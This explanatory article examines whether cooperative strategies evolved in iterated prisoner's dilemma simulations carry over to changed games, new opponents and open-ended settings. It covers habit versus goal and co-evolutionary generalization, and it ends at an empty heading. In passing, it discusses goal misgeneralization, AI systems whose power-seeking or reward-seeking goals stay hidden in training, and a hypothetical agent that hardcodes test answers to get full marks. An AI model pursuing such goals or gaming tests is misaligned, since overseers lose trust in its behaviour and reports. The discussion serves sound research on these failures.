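# Do Cooperative Strategies Evolved in Simple Games Carry Over to Open-Ended Environments?

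## What is a game-evolved cooperative strategy, and what counts as transfer?

Biologists, economists and computer scientists study how self-interested individuals come to help one another. Much of this work uses computer simulations in which a population of players follows simple rules for playing a game. Rules that score well are copied more, and the ones that survive are often cooperative. A game-evolved cooperative strategy is one of these surviving cooperative rules. It specifies what a player does in one particular game, and it spread because cooperating scored well there. The strategy transfers if its useful behavior holds up, with no further selection, in a situation that differs from the one in which it evolved.

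### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this research uses one game. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The political scientist Axelrod (1984), in the chapter *The Problem of Cooperation*, used payoffs that many later studies have kept:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
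| **Player defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

A payoff table is a prisoner's dilemma if it meets two conditions. The first, T > R > P > S, creates the dilemma just described. The second, 2R > T + S, ensures that players earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, steady cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, while taking turns averages 2.5.

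Playing the game repeatedly can let players escape mutual defection, provided that they don't know when it will stop. If they know that round ten is the last, both defect in it because there are no later rounds to affect. Their choices in round nine then can't change what happens in round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Theorists therefore make the end uncertain by having the players meet again after each round with probability w. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w) (Sigmund, 1998, *The Social Life of Automata*), which is ten rounds at w = 0.9. A player who earns x points in every round can expect x/(1 − w) in total.

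### Why reciprocity can win

A strategy is a rule that specifies an action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of play. The most famous one is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two tournaments of computer programs that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both.

If w = 0.9 and the partner plays tit-for-tat, a player who also plays tit-for-tat gets 3 points every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A constant defector gets 5 points in the first round and, because the partner retaliates, 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of T + wP/(1 − w) = 5 + 9 = 14. The defector outscores its partner, who gets 9, but does worse than it would have by playing tit-for-tat, because success in a tournament or an evolving population depends on total points.

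This needs other reciprocators. Constant defectors get 10 points from one another, while a lone tit-for-tat player among them gets 9. Axelrod proposed that reciprocators could arrive in a cluster. If a share p of their interactions is with each other, they average 30p + 9(1 − p) points, which exceeds 10 once p is above 1/21, a little under 5 percent.

Tit-for-tat also needs a long enough future to sustain cooperation. A player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − w²). At w = 0.9 that is about 26 points, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. Alternating beats steady cooperation when w is below 2/3, and constant defection also beats it when w is below 1/2.

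So reciprocity wins only under some conditions. A population of constant defectors can resist any single newcomer at every value of w, and when w is high no strategy is best against all partners. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) show that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, a state in which nobody gains by switching strategy alone, can be upset by some sequence of mutants. Unless the researcher limits the strategies to a finite set, simulated populations move between equilibria with more and less cooperation. A cooperative strategy taken from such a simulation comes from one population at one moment, and the same population might have looked quite different later.

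### How a strategy evolves

For evolution to work on a strategy, a program must be able to store it, copy it and alter it slightly. The simplest encoding is a lookup table, which lists a response for each possible history of play. A memory-one strategy depends only on the last round. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, represents it as four probabilities of cooperating, which apply after mutual cooperation, after only the partner defected, after only the player defected, and after mutual defection. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and constant defection is (0, 0, 0, 0). Strategies with longer memories need longer tables. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a string of 70 letters to cover every history of three rounds, and evolved strategies in this form that mostly resembled tit-for-tat.

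A finite-state machine represents a strategy with a few internal states instead of a list of histories. The current state and the partner's last move determine the next action and the next state. Tit-for-tat needs only two states. Miller (1989) evolved such machines and found that populations developed differently under perfect and imperfect information.

Neural networks are a third option. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) built small networks with 17 inputs that summarize the match so far, such as the partner's first two moves and each side's running total of defections. Evolution adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each input pushes the output toward cooperation or defection.

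The choice of encoding limits transfer before selection starts. A memory-one table has four entries, each about whether to cooperate or defect. If the player could also make an offer or walk away, the table would not specify when to do so.

With an encoding in hand, the evolutionary algorithm is a short loop. In the default settings of Harper and colleagues, one generation goes like this:

1. **Play.** Each of 40 candidates plays many matches against a large, fixed collection of opponents, most of them from the research literature.
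2. **Score.** The program works out each candidate's average payoff.
3. **Copy.** The ten best candidates go through to the next generation.
4. **Mutate.** The program fills the other 30 places with variants. It splices parts of successful strategies together and makes random changes, at a mutation rate of 10 percent.

The loop runs for 500 generations, and candidates survive based only on their scores. The procedure doesn't check whether a candidate cooperated, or whether its cooperation came from a fixed habit or something more like an aim.

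Other researchers drop the fixed opponents and let the population play against itself. In Nowak's model, an individual compares its score with that of a randomly chosen role model. If each individual picks one co-player per generation, the individual adopts the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_R − π_F)/2)), where π_R and π_F are the scores of the role model and the individual, and β sets how strongly score differences affect copying. With β = 10, a role model who is 0.2 points ahead is copied about 73 percent of the time, and one with an equal score is copied half the time. Occasionally an individual mutates, picking a random new strategy instead of considering a role model's.

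Two researchers can evolve strategies in the same game and end up with quite different ones to transfer, because the results depend heavily on the settings of the evolutionary loop. With 100 individuals and rare mutation, populations stayed stuck at low payoffs in many of Nowak's prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 individuals and a mutation rate of 1 percent, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in all of them.

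### What can change after selection

Axelrod's 1984 book states that players in the basic game can't make binding promises, learn about each other by watching third parties, leave, or alter each other's payoffs. Any of these restrictions may not hold outside the simulation, and the changes fall into four kinds.

A strategy's score depends on its opponents. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the surviving 1980 code and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs. They then added 209 newer strategies, for a field of 272. The best of the original entries, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat by Otto Borufsen, came 16th, and tit-for-tat finished below it.

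Raising the sucker's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0 to 2 turns it into a different game, called Snowdrift. Defection is still the better reply to a cooperator (5 against 3), but cooperation is now the better reply to a defector (2 against 1). Two players who take turns defecting now average 3.5 points a round, while two tit-for-tat players, who cooperate in every round, get only 3.

Tit-for-tat responds to defection with defection, which makes sense partly because the players cannot change partners. If they can leave and find someone new, leaving may work better than retaliating. Defectors also benefit from this option, since they can exploit a partner once and leave before the partner can retaliate.

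**Stakes** are how much the players can gain or lose, including in future rounds. Multiplying all four payoffs by 100 leaves both conditions of the dilemma intact. A lookup table would make the same moves because the payoffs are not among its inputs, though people may well react. A shrinking future does more to undermine cooperation. Axelrod's example is a manufacturer close to bankruptcy, whose best customers begin to refuse payment and complain of defects or late delivery. If w, the weight of each round relative to the one before, falls from 0.9 to 0.4, constant defection against tit-for-tat earns about 5.7 points and steady cooperation only 5.

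An open-ended environment, which has no fixed list of actions or payoff table, can change all four at once. It may not even be clear which act is cooperative.

### Breakdown, help and harm

After a change like these, the cooperation can break down, persist and still help, or persist but now do harm. Only cooperation that persists and still helps counts as transfer.

A single mistake can disrupt cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. If one defects by accident, the partner retaliates, the first player retaliates in turn, and the two fall into alternating defections, as Sigmund describes. Each then averages 2.5 points a round. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point a round. If mistakes are rare but keep happening, the long-run average is 2.25 points, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing a coin.

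Harper and colleagues found cases where evolved behavior survived the same kind of disturbance. They entered strategies that had evolved without errors into a tournament of 176 strategies where 5 percent of all moves flipped at random. Three of the evolved strategies came fourth, fifth and sixth by score. A high rank doesn't prove that cooperation survived, though. Under these payoffs, a player can outscore a partner only by defecting more often. The neural network that came fourth outscored its partner in about 138 of 175 matches, up from 43 without errors, so it was usually the less cooperative player. The small finite-state machine that came fifth outscored its partner in only about 74 matches, so it is the better example of cooperation that still worked.

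Harm is easiest to see with a player who always cooperates. Among tit-for-tat players, this rule earns the same 30 points as tit-for-tat, so selection favors neither and the unconditional rule can spread by chance. Against a constant defector, it keeps cooperating, earns nothing, and gives the defector 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 points. An observer who counted only cooperative moves would record full cooperation in both settings. Nowak finds that cooperative populations are typically lost through this kind of drift, in which reciprocators become too lenient.

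Cooperation can also harm people outside the game. Axelrod mentions a firm that keeps its prices high because it expects its only major rival to do the same. Both firms gain, and their customers pay more. The payoff table has no entry for customers, so a strategy that evolved under it was not selected for how it treats them.

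## How does a cooperative habit differ from a cooperative goal?

A player with a cooperative habit follows a rule that produced cooperation in the game where it evolved, and keeps following it even if it stops producing cooperation. A player with a cooperative goal tries to achieve good joint outcomes, and changes its actions when circumstances change. The two players can make exactly the same moves in the original game and differ only when the game changes, so a strategy's record in the original game is a poor guide to whether its cooperation will transfer.

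### Why selection can't separate them

Selection acts on scores, which depend on moves. If two rules make the same move after every history that comes up in the game, they earn the same points from the same partners, so selection can't favor one over the other. Which rule becomes common then depends on chance and on what the encoding can express.

More selection doesn't help, because two such rules would still score the same after a million generations. More accurate scoring doesn't help either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about AI training. An agent trained on labels that are always correct may learn to predict either the correct label or the label its human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal on the training data.

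Variety in play helps selection shape more of a strategy. Axelrod's lookup tables had 64 entries for the possible histories of three rounds (four outcomes per round, so 4³). When two such tables cooperate steadily with each other, they use only one of these entries after the opening, and mutations can rewrite most of the others without changing either score. If players sometimes make mistakes, more entries come into use and selection starts to shape them. But mistakes vary only the history of play, so while the payoffs stay fixed, selection cannot shape how a rule would respond to different payoffs.

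Two rules can also produce different behavior and still get the same score. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, gives a hypothetical example of two agents told to fix a bug in a program and scored on whether the code passes a fixed set of tests. One agent hardcodes answers to the failing cases and the other repairs the underlying fault, but both get full marks.

### Three agents and two tests

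Consider three agents that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs and a 90 percent chance of another round.

- The copier plays tit-for-tat.
- The joint maximizer picks whatever earns the two players the most points together. Mutual cooperation earns them 6 a round, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so it cooperates whatever its partner does.
- The self-interested maximizer picks whatever earns it the most in the long run, on the assumption that its partner will retaliate as tit-for-tat does. With so long a future, steady cooperation pays best, so it cooperates too.

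Any two of these agents will cooperate in every round and earn 3 points each per round. The self-interested maximizer could exploit a joint maximizer, which never retaliates, but it doesn't learn this because it never defects. A partner that always defects would reveal one difference, because the copier would defect in return while the joint maximizer would keep cooperating and earn nothing. Without such a partner, even a complete record of the matches wouldn't show which agent was which.

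The first test changes the payoffs so that the action formerly called "defect" is best for everyone. It helps to drop the old names and call cooperating the first action and defecting the second. The player's own payoffs are now:

| | Partner plays first | Partner plays second |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays first** | 1 | 2 |
| **Player plays second** | 3 | 4 |

Switching to the second action gains a player 2 points whatever the partner does, and gains the partner 1 point. There is no longer a dilemma, so both maximizers switch. Two copiers start with the first action and keep copying each other, so each can expect 10 points from a match that could have given it 40. Researchers have seen a similar failure in a language model trained to cooperate, which kept cooperating when this lowered the joint payoff.

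The tester should pair each agent with its own kind. A copier paired with either maximizer would play the second action from round two onward only because it copies its partner, yet it would appear to have responded to the new payoffs.

The second test uses the original payoffs, but the experimenter announces that the next round is the last. The copier cannot take in announcements, so it repeats its partner's cooperation. The joint maximizer cooperates because cooperating still earns the pair 6 points instead of 5. The self-interested maximizer defects because its partner will have no chance to retaliate.

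| Agent | Original game | Second action best for everyone | Last round announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Cooperates | Stays on the first action | Cooperates |
| Joint maximizer | Cooperates | Switches to the second action | Cooperates |
| Self-interested maximizer | Cooperates | Switches to the second action | Defects |

It takes both tests to tell the three apart. The payoff test alone would group the two maximizers together, though only the joint maximizer has a cooperative goal. Someone who ran only the last-round test could mistake the copier's automatic reply for goodwill. Both tests work only if the agent can find out what has changed. A joint maximizer that didn't know about the new payoffs would also stay on the first action, out of ignorance rather than habit.

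Psychologists have a standard test of this kind, called outcome devaluation. They train a person or animal to perform an action that earns some outcome, then make the outcome worthless. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains that the action stops if it was goal-directed and continues if it was habitual. The same paper also relies on interventions on the agent, because a simple task can be solved in many ways and behavior alone constrains the explanation very little. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) adds that habit and goal can jointly produce one action. The agents researchers study are therefore likely to be harder to classify than the three described above.

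### Goal misgeneralization

Machine-learning researchers named and first demonstrated a related failure, goal misgeneralization, in 2021 and 2022. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that it earns more reward. Its best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

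Reaching the coin and running right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to run right. To see whether it was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior.

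Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimize something else. The agent's behavior must look goal-directed, which distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a broader definition that covers any learning system, whether or not it represents a goal internally. In the new setting, the system must perform some task other than the intended one well, while still being capable of the intended one. They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if it can be quickly tuned to perform it.

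In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalized repeatedly, even though its inputs included past rewards. In another example, they prompted a language model with ten worked arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown variables that the model had to ask about. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question, though "habit" would describe it just as well.

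Neither paper gave a way to predict which of the possible goals an agent would learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) has since made some progress in predicting this from an agent's training history.

### Where the parallel with evolved strategies holds and fails

In the prisoner's dilemma, playing the action called "cooperate" goes together with producing a good joint outcome, just as running right went together with reaching the coin in CoinRun training. A strategy tied to the action therefore scores the same as one tied to the outcome, and a change that separates the two reveals which kind it is. As in CoinRun, the remedy is to vary what has always been constant, here the link between the action and the outcome.

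The parallel fails for a lookup table, which has no goal to misgeneralize. In the changed game, tit-for-tat still follows its four entries. The definition used by Langosco and colleagues requires goal-directed behavior, which two copiers stuck on the worst outcome don't seem to show. The broader definition from Shah and colleagues leaves more room for argument. They discuss a toy flight-booking assistant with three adjustable weights and, for simplicity, treat changing those weights directly as quick tuning. By that standard, a four-entry table is capable of playing the second action, since someone could rewrite its entries. One could then say that it pursues the goal of matching its partner, but this adds no information, since the table already specifies every move.

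The two cases also differ in what the score rewards. CoinRun rewarded what its designers wanted, a collected coin, whereas selection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma rewards a player's own points, and cooperation spreads only where it earns them. A self-interested maximizer that defects in the announced last round is therefore pursuing what selection scored. A joint maximizer accepts 3 points when it could have had 5, so by the measure of the score, the agent with the cooperative goal has misgeneralized. A researcher who hopes that selection on individual payoffs will produce real concern for joint outcomes is hoping for this kind of misgeneralization.

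A goal transfers better than a habit, but the wrong goal can also do more damage. A copier in the wrong game makes poor moves from a fixed list. An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can use those skills to reach bad outcomes, which is why Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than incompetence. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, which follows up a forum post by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, applies the same reasoning to current AI systems. A system that seeks long-term power, one that seeks reward, and one with a patchwork of narrow tendencies tuned to its training tasks might all behave identically in training. According to the post, the patchwork is probably the least likely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently after deployment.

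### Organisms and their adaptations

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) drew a similar distinction in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, writing that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Organisms inherit mechanisms that selection favored for helping their ancestors and their ancestors' kin to reproduce. Those mechanisms produce behavior in the present, whether or not the behavior still helps.

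Their example is a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. In their view, one should ask what mechanism produces her taste for salt and how that mechanism suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, rather than how salting her eggs increases her fitness. The taste can persist after the supply has changed.

Tooby and Cosmides think that some evolved mechanisms probably work by seeking immediate goals, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They doubt that any computational system could have fitness itself as a goal, though they acknowledge that some colleagues disagree. If they are right, selection can produce either a player that copies its partner's moves or one that cares about its partner, but even the player that cares does not aim to spread its strategy.

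A chess program only executes instructions, yet it is still correct to say that it maximizes the expected value of its position. Because both descriptions can be true of the same system, the test is again how it behaves when conditions change. The program finds strong moves in positions nobody has seen before, so its goal is more than a list of replies. But that goal is to maximize the value its programmers wrote down, which can differ from winning. If the rules changed so that losing one's pieces won the game, a program with the old evaluation would go on protecting them.

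### Do evolved players understand their game?

A player who copies others can cooperate without understanding why cooperation pays, and many models of evolved cooperation depend on players like that. In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) describe much of the theory as neutral at best on whether individuals understand the game they are playing. They look in particular at cultural models, where people imitate whoever scores well. Someone who understood the game would instead compare what each of their own actions would earn, given what they expect others to do. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, that comparison always favors defection. Cooperation in these models therefore requires that players not understand the game, unless another mechanism, such as kinship, is at work.

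The argument doesn't rule out informed cooperation in repeated games, where the self-interested maximizer cooperates because it understands its game. Akdeniz and van Veelen also report that people are quite accurate at telling which games are likely to continue. Tit-for-tat can't do this, since it has no input for the chance of another round. At least some human cooperation must therefore involve more than copying a partner's last move, though the finding doesn't show whether people are also acting on concern for others or on foresight about their own interests.

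### Can a flexible enough habit pass for a goal?

A skeptic could object that a larger table would also pass the two tests. Tit-for-tat's table has four entries. Adding one input for which of the two payoff tables applies and another for whether this is the last round brings it to 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 entries. If those entries hold the joint maximizer's choices, the table gives the joint maximizer's answers in both tests. A large enough table can pass any finite set of tests in this way, so passing them can never strictly prove that an agent has a goal.

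Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, accept that whether a system follows a rule or pursues a goal is partly a matter of description. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimizes. Both descriptions fit a thermostat about equally well, since "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". For the neural network that picked moves in the go-playing program AlphaGo, the rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at go takes a few words to state.

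Starting from even odds, they calculate the probability that the system is an agent as M_g/(M_g + M_d). Here M_g is the probability that goal-based descriptions, averaged over many possible goals, assign to the observed behavior, and M_d is the corresponding probability for rule-based descriptions.

Langosco and colleagues applied this method to paths through a small grid. It assigned a 99.99 percent probability that a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal came from an agent, but a system that had memorized the path could also have produced it. When the researchers moved the start, such a system got stuck, and the probability fell to about 7 percent. A system that headed for the goal's old location still counted as an agent, correctly, because it was pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. The researchers caution that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

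The grid also suggests that a tester can answer the skeptic by continuing to change the situation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions came to have different effects. The 16-entry table fails this test when a tester introduces a third set of payoffs, such as Snowdrift, because it has no entries for them. In Snowdrift, one-sided defection earns the pair 7 points and mutual cooperation earns 6, so the joint maximizer would look for a way to take turns defecting. The table's builder could add entries for Snowdrift, but would have to do the same for every new game, while the goal of maximizing joint payoff already covers them all. Each new game that an agent handles well on the first attempt makes the goal a better explanation of its behavior than the table.

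Adaptation counts as transfer only if it happens without further training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that pursued the moved coin, but the agent kept learning in the changed levels, though without reward information. An evolving population is a more extreme case. If the payoffs changed as in the first test, players of the second action would outscore copiers and spread. The population would adapt, but each copier would stay as rigid as before.

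Many real systems will probably combine goals and habits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model in grid worlds where it sometimes needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal. The model succeeded every time. In another grid, it had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model still pursued the goal in its prompt, but the useless key influenced which route it chose. The paper conjectures that this was a habit from training, where the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

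## Do evolved strategies still work against opponents they never met?

The mildest change a researcher can make is to keep the game's actions and payoffs the same and bring in new opponents. The strategy therefore still has a response for everything that happens, but it may do badly because selection favored responses that worked against the old opponents. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, in which a learner picks up the peculiarities of its training examples and then performs worse on new ones.

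### Axelrod's eight opponents

In an early example, a 1987 experiment, Axelrod encoded each strategy as a string of 70 letters. Sixty-four letters give the responses to past play, and the other six supply an imaginary history for the opening rounds, when there is no real one yet. This allows 2^70 strategies, or about 10^21.

Axelrod took the opponents from his second tournament, which had 62 entries. He found that eight could represent the rest, because a rule's results against those eight explained 98 percent of the variance in tournament scores. In each of 40 runs, a random starting population of 20 strategies evolved for 50 generations, playing 151-move matches against each of the eight.

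The evolved rules made the same choice as tit-for-tat 95 percent of the time, and most of them cooperated almost completely with seven of the eight opponents. But in 11 runs the median strategy scored at least 450 points, compared with 428 for tit-for-tat. It scored higher by exploiting one of the eight opponents, which led to somewhat less cooperation with two others.

These 11 populations always defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, and used the partner's reply to identify its strategy. They then moved to mutual cooperation with most of the partners they couldn't exploit and exploited the one they could. No entry in the original tournament had done this.

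A simplified strategy of this kind, which I'll call the prober, shows how much depends on the field. The prober defects in round one and cooperates in round two. If the partner didn't retaliate in round two, the prober defects for the rest of the match. If the partner did retaliate, the prober goes back to cooperating, but gives up and defects for good if the partner retaliates again. Over 151 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, the scores are:

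| Partner | Prober's score | Tit-for-tat's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 753 | 453 |
| Tit-for-tat | 452 | 453 |
| Defects forever after one defection | 153 | 453 |

In a field of one unconditional cooperator and nine tit-for-tat players, the prober averages 482 points, compared with 453 for tit-for-tat. When unforgiving players replace the nine tit-for-tat players, the prober's average falls to 213, while tit-for-tat still averages 453.

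Axelrod thought his exploiters were "probably not very robust in other environments", though the chapter gives no scores against other opponents. He also pointed out that if the opponents reproduced according to their own scores, the exploited one would become rarer and the exploiters would lose their advantage. The 98 percent figure need not hold for the unusual rules that evolution found, because it described rules that people had written for the whole tournament, while evolution searched specifically for rules that did well against the eight opponents.

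New opponents can also create histories of play that were rare during evolution, so selection has not shaped the responses to them. Axelrod noticed that such responses could spread through a whole population just because its few ancestors happened to share them.

### Scoring against every possible opponent

In ten more runs, Axelrod dropped the eight opponents and had the strategies play one another, so the opponents changed along with the strategies (co-evolution). Cooperation fell at first because few partners responded to it, then began to recover after ten or twenty generations as reciprocators spread.

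Co-evolution makes scores harder to interpret, since a strategy may score well only because the rest of its population is weak. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) also describes how each generation can beat the one before it without the latest beating the first, much as paper beats rock and scissors beat paper but scissors lose to rock. A population can therefore seem to improve indefinitely while cycling through the same strategies.

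What researchers need is a yardstick outside the population. Chong, Tiño and Yao (2008), in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, define a strategy's generalization performance as its average result against all possible opponents. If there are M of them, all equally likely, and G_i(j) is the result of strategy i against opponent j, then:

G_i = (1/M) × Σ_j G_i(j)

M is usually too large for anyone to compute this sum. If strategies are deterministic and remember one round, the ordinary game has only 32 of them. With three levels of cooperation to choose from there are 59,049, and with four there are about 17 billion. Chong and colleagues therefore play the strategy against a random sample of N opponents and use the average result, Ĝ_i, as the estimate. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often the estimate can be off by ε or more:

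P(|Ĝ_i − G_i| ≥ ε) ≤ R²/(4Nε²)

With a sample of 100,000 opponents, the chance that the estimated average result is off by 1 percent or more of the gap between the best and worst possible results is at most 1/(4 × 100,000 × 0.01²), or 2.5 percent. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible opponents, so the same sample size works however many there are. In the three-level game, where the true average could be computed, the actual errors were smaller than the bound allows.

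The definition leaves open what counts as a good result, which could be the average payoff or whether strategy i outscored its opponent. By the second measure, constant defection has the highest possible generalization performance, even though it never cooperates. Quite different strategies do well on the two measures. In Harper and colleagues' tournament, a constant defector outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents, but none of the 15 strategies with the highest payoffs was among the 15 with the most wins.

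### Does a more diverse population help?

In *Generalization and Diversity in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiňo and Yao used the four-level game to test whether meeting a wider range of opponents during evolution produces better all-round players. Populations of 30 memory-one strategies evolved against one another for 600 generations, with or without a method for keeping them varied. The researchers then counted how many opponents the best strategy outscored, first among 100,000 random ones and then among 20 strong ones. To find each strong opponent, they had a million random strategies play each other and kept the top scorer.

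They also estimated how well the top five strategies would do as a team, assuming a perfect selector that always sent in the best of the five. These are some of the results, averaged over 30 runs:

| Method | Best strategy vs. random opponents | Best strategy vs. strong opponents | Top five as a team vs. random opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary co-evolution, 5% mutation | 62% | 31% | 74% |
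| Ordinary co-evolution, 25% mutation | 47% | 18% | 82% |
| Implicit fitness sharing | 55% | 23% | 92% |
| Competitive fitness sharing | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Under ordinary co-evolution, the best strategy's success rate halved when the opponents were strong. Raising the mutation rate produced specialists that together could beat more opponents, provided that something could choose the right one each time, but it didn't produce better individuals. Implicit fitness sharing, which splits the credit for doing well against an opponent among the strategies that tie for best, had a similar effect.

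Competitive fitness sharing did far better. It gives a strategy more credit for beating an opponent that few others in the population can beat. I doubt that the diversity this encourages explains the whole gain, because ordinary co-evolution selected on total payoff, while this method selected on wins, which the test also counted. Since constant defection does best on this test, a population could reach 90 percent by becoming less cooperative.

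A more direct approach is to select for generalization itself. In *Improving generalization performance in co-evolutionary learning*, small samples of test strategies guide the search. The evolved players generalize better than those from ordinary co-evolution in the prisoner's dilemma and the board game Othello.

### Training against almost everyone

Harper and colleagues instead used a large field of training opponents, drawn from a collection of more than 170 strategies. They trained lookup tables, finite-state machines, neural networks and hidden Markov models, which are state machines that change state at random with set probabilities. In a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match and 50,000 repetitions, trained strategies took the top 11 places by median score, and tit-for-tat won none of the repetitions. The best trained strategies never defected first but were quick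 to retaliate.

This only partly tested the trained strategies against new opponents, because they had already met much of the field in training. But most had trained on an earlier version of the collection that lacked several of the opponents, including DBS, the best human-designed strategy. They still beat DBS, which is some evidence of transfer. Harper and colleagues caution that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents.

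The training objective also affected how strategies treated unfamiliar opponents. When the researchers selected for the ability to take over a population, two of the resulting strategies were handshakers, which use their opening moves to recognize copies of themselves. They outscored about 138 and 136 of their 175 opponents, compared with 57 or fewer for the top 11. A handshaker's cooperation with copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat other strategies.

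Random errors make even familiar opponents behave in unfamiliar ways. Harper and colleagues trained some strategies without errors and others with 5 percent of moves flipped, and entered both groups in tournaments of both kinds:

| Strategy | Errors in training | Score without errors | Score with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | None | 2.955 (1st) | Outside the top 15 |
| 16-state machine | None | 2.952 (3rd) | 2.375 (10th) |
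| 16-state machine | 5% | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |
| Five-node neural network | None | 2.912 (7th) | 2.410 (4th) |
| Five-node neural network | 5% | 2.864 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) |

Errors lowered all the leading scores, so the fair comparison is between two strategies of the same type, one trained with errors and one without. Training with errors lowered the scores of the state machine and the network by 0.03 to 0.05 points a round in the tournament without errors, and raised them by 0.12 to 0.14 in the tournament with errors. It is therefore a good choice for anyone who doesn't know which conditions to expect.

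The lookup table won without errors but dropped out of the top 15 when errors were added. Harper and colleagues suggest that a table based on the last two rounds struggles because the same few moves might be a probe, an apology or a retaliation. Specializing in errors also has a drawback. DBS, which was designed to cope with them, came first at a 5 percent error rate but 12th without errors. With its default settings, it didn't win at 1 percent either.

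### Strategies written by language models

Researchers now also use language models to evolve strategies. The model rewrites a strategy's program code, the new version plays matches, and the best versions are rewritten again. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used this method for a simulated game of capture-the-flag at sea, with three boats on each side. This adversarial game poses no cooperation dilemma, because one program controls all three boats on a side and the two sides have no joint gain to pursue. The results are therefore relevant to overfitting to opponents but not to whether cooperation transfers.

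Li and colleagues compared their own system, FAMOU, with two others, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. Each ran for 400 iterations from the same four hand-written programs. They then tested the results against five opponents that had been used during evolution and five that had been held out, with 20 games per opponent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, the average win rates over three runs were:

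| System | Opponents seen during evolution | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% |

Someone who looked only at the first column would have picked the wrong system. Both systems faced the same ten unseen opponents, so even if those opponents were harder, difficulty alone can't explain why one system lost 44 percentage points and the other 13.

FAMOU differs from the other two systems in three ways. It adds each new champion to the pool of opponents, gives extra weight to the opponent that the champion does worst against, and confirms promising programs over 20 games per opponent instead of three. Three-game scores barely predicted scores from longer tests (rank correlation 0.11).

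It isn't clear which of the three closed the gap. Li and colleagues removed them one at a time, but with a single run each, and only removing the longer tests made a statistically significant difference to overall performance. FAMOU also used more computing power for the same number of iterations. Its strategy later faced other teams' programs in a 2026 competition, where it placed first in the round-robin on physical hardware and third in simulation.

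### What a single average leaves out

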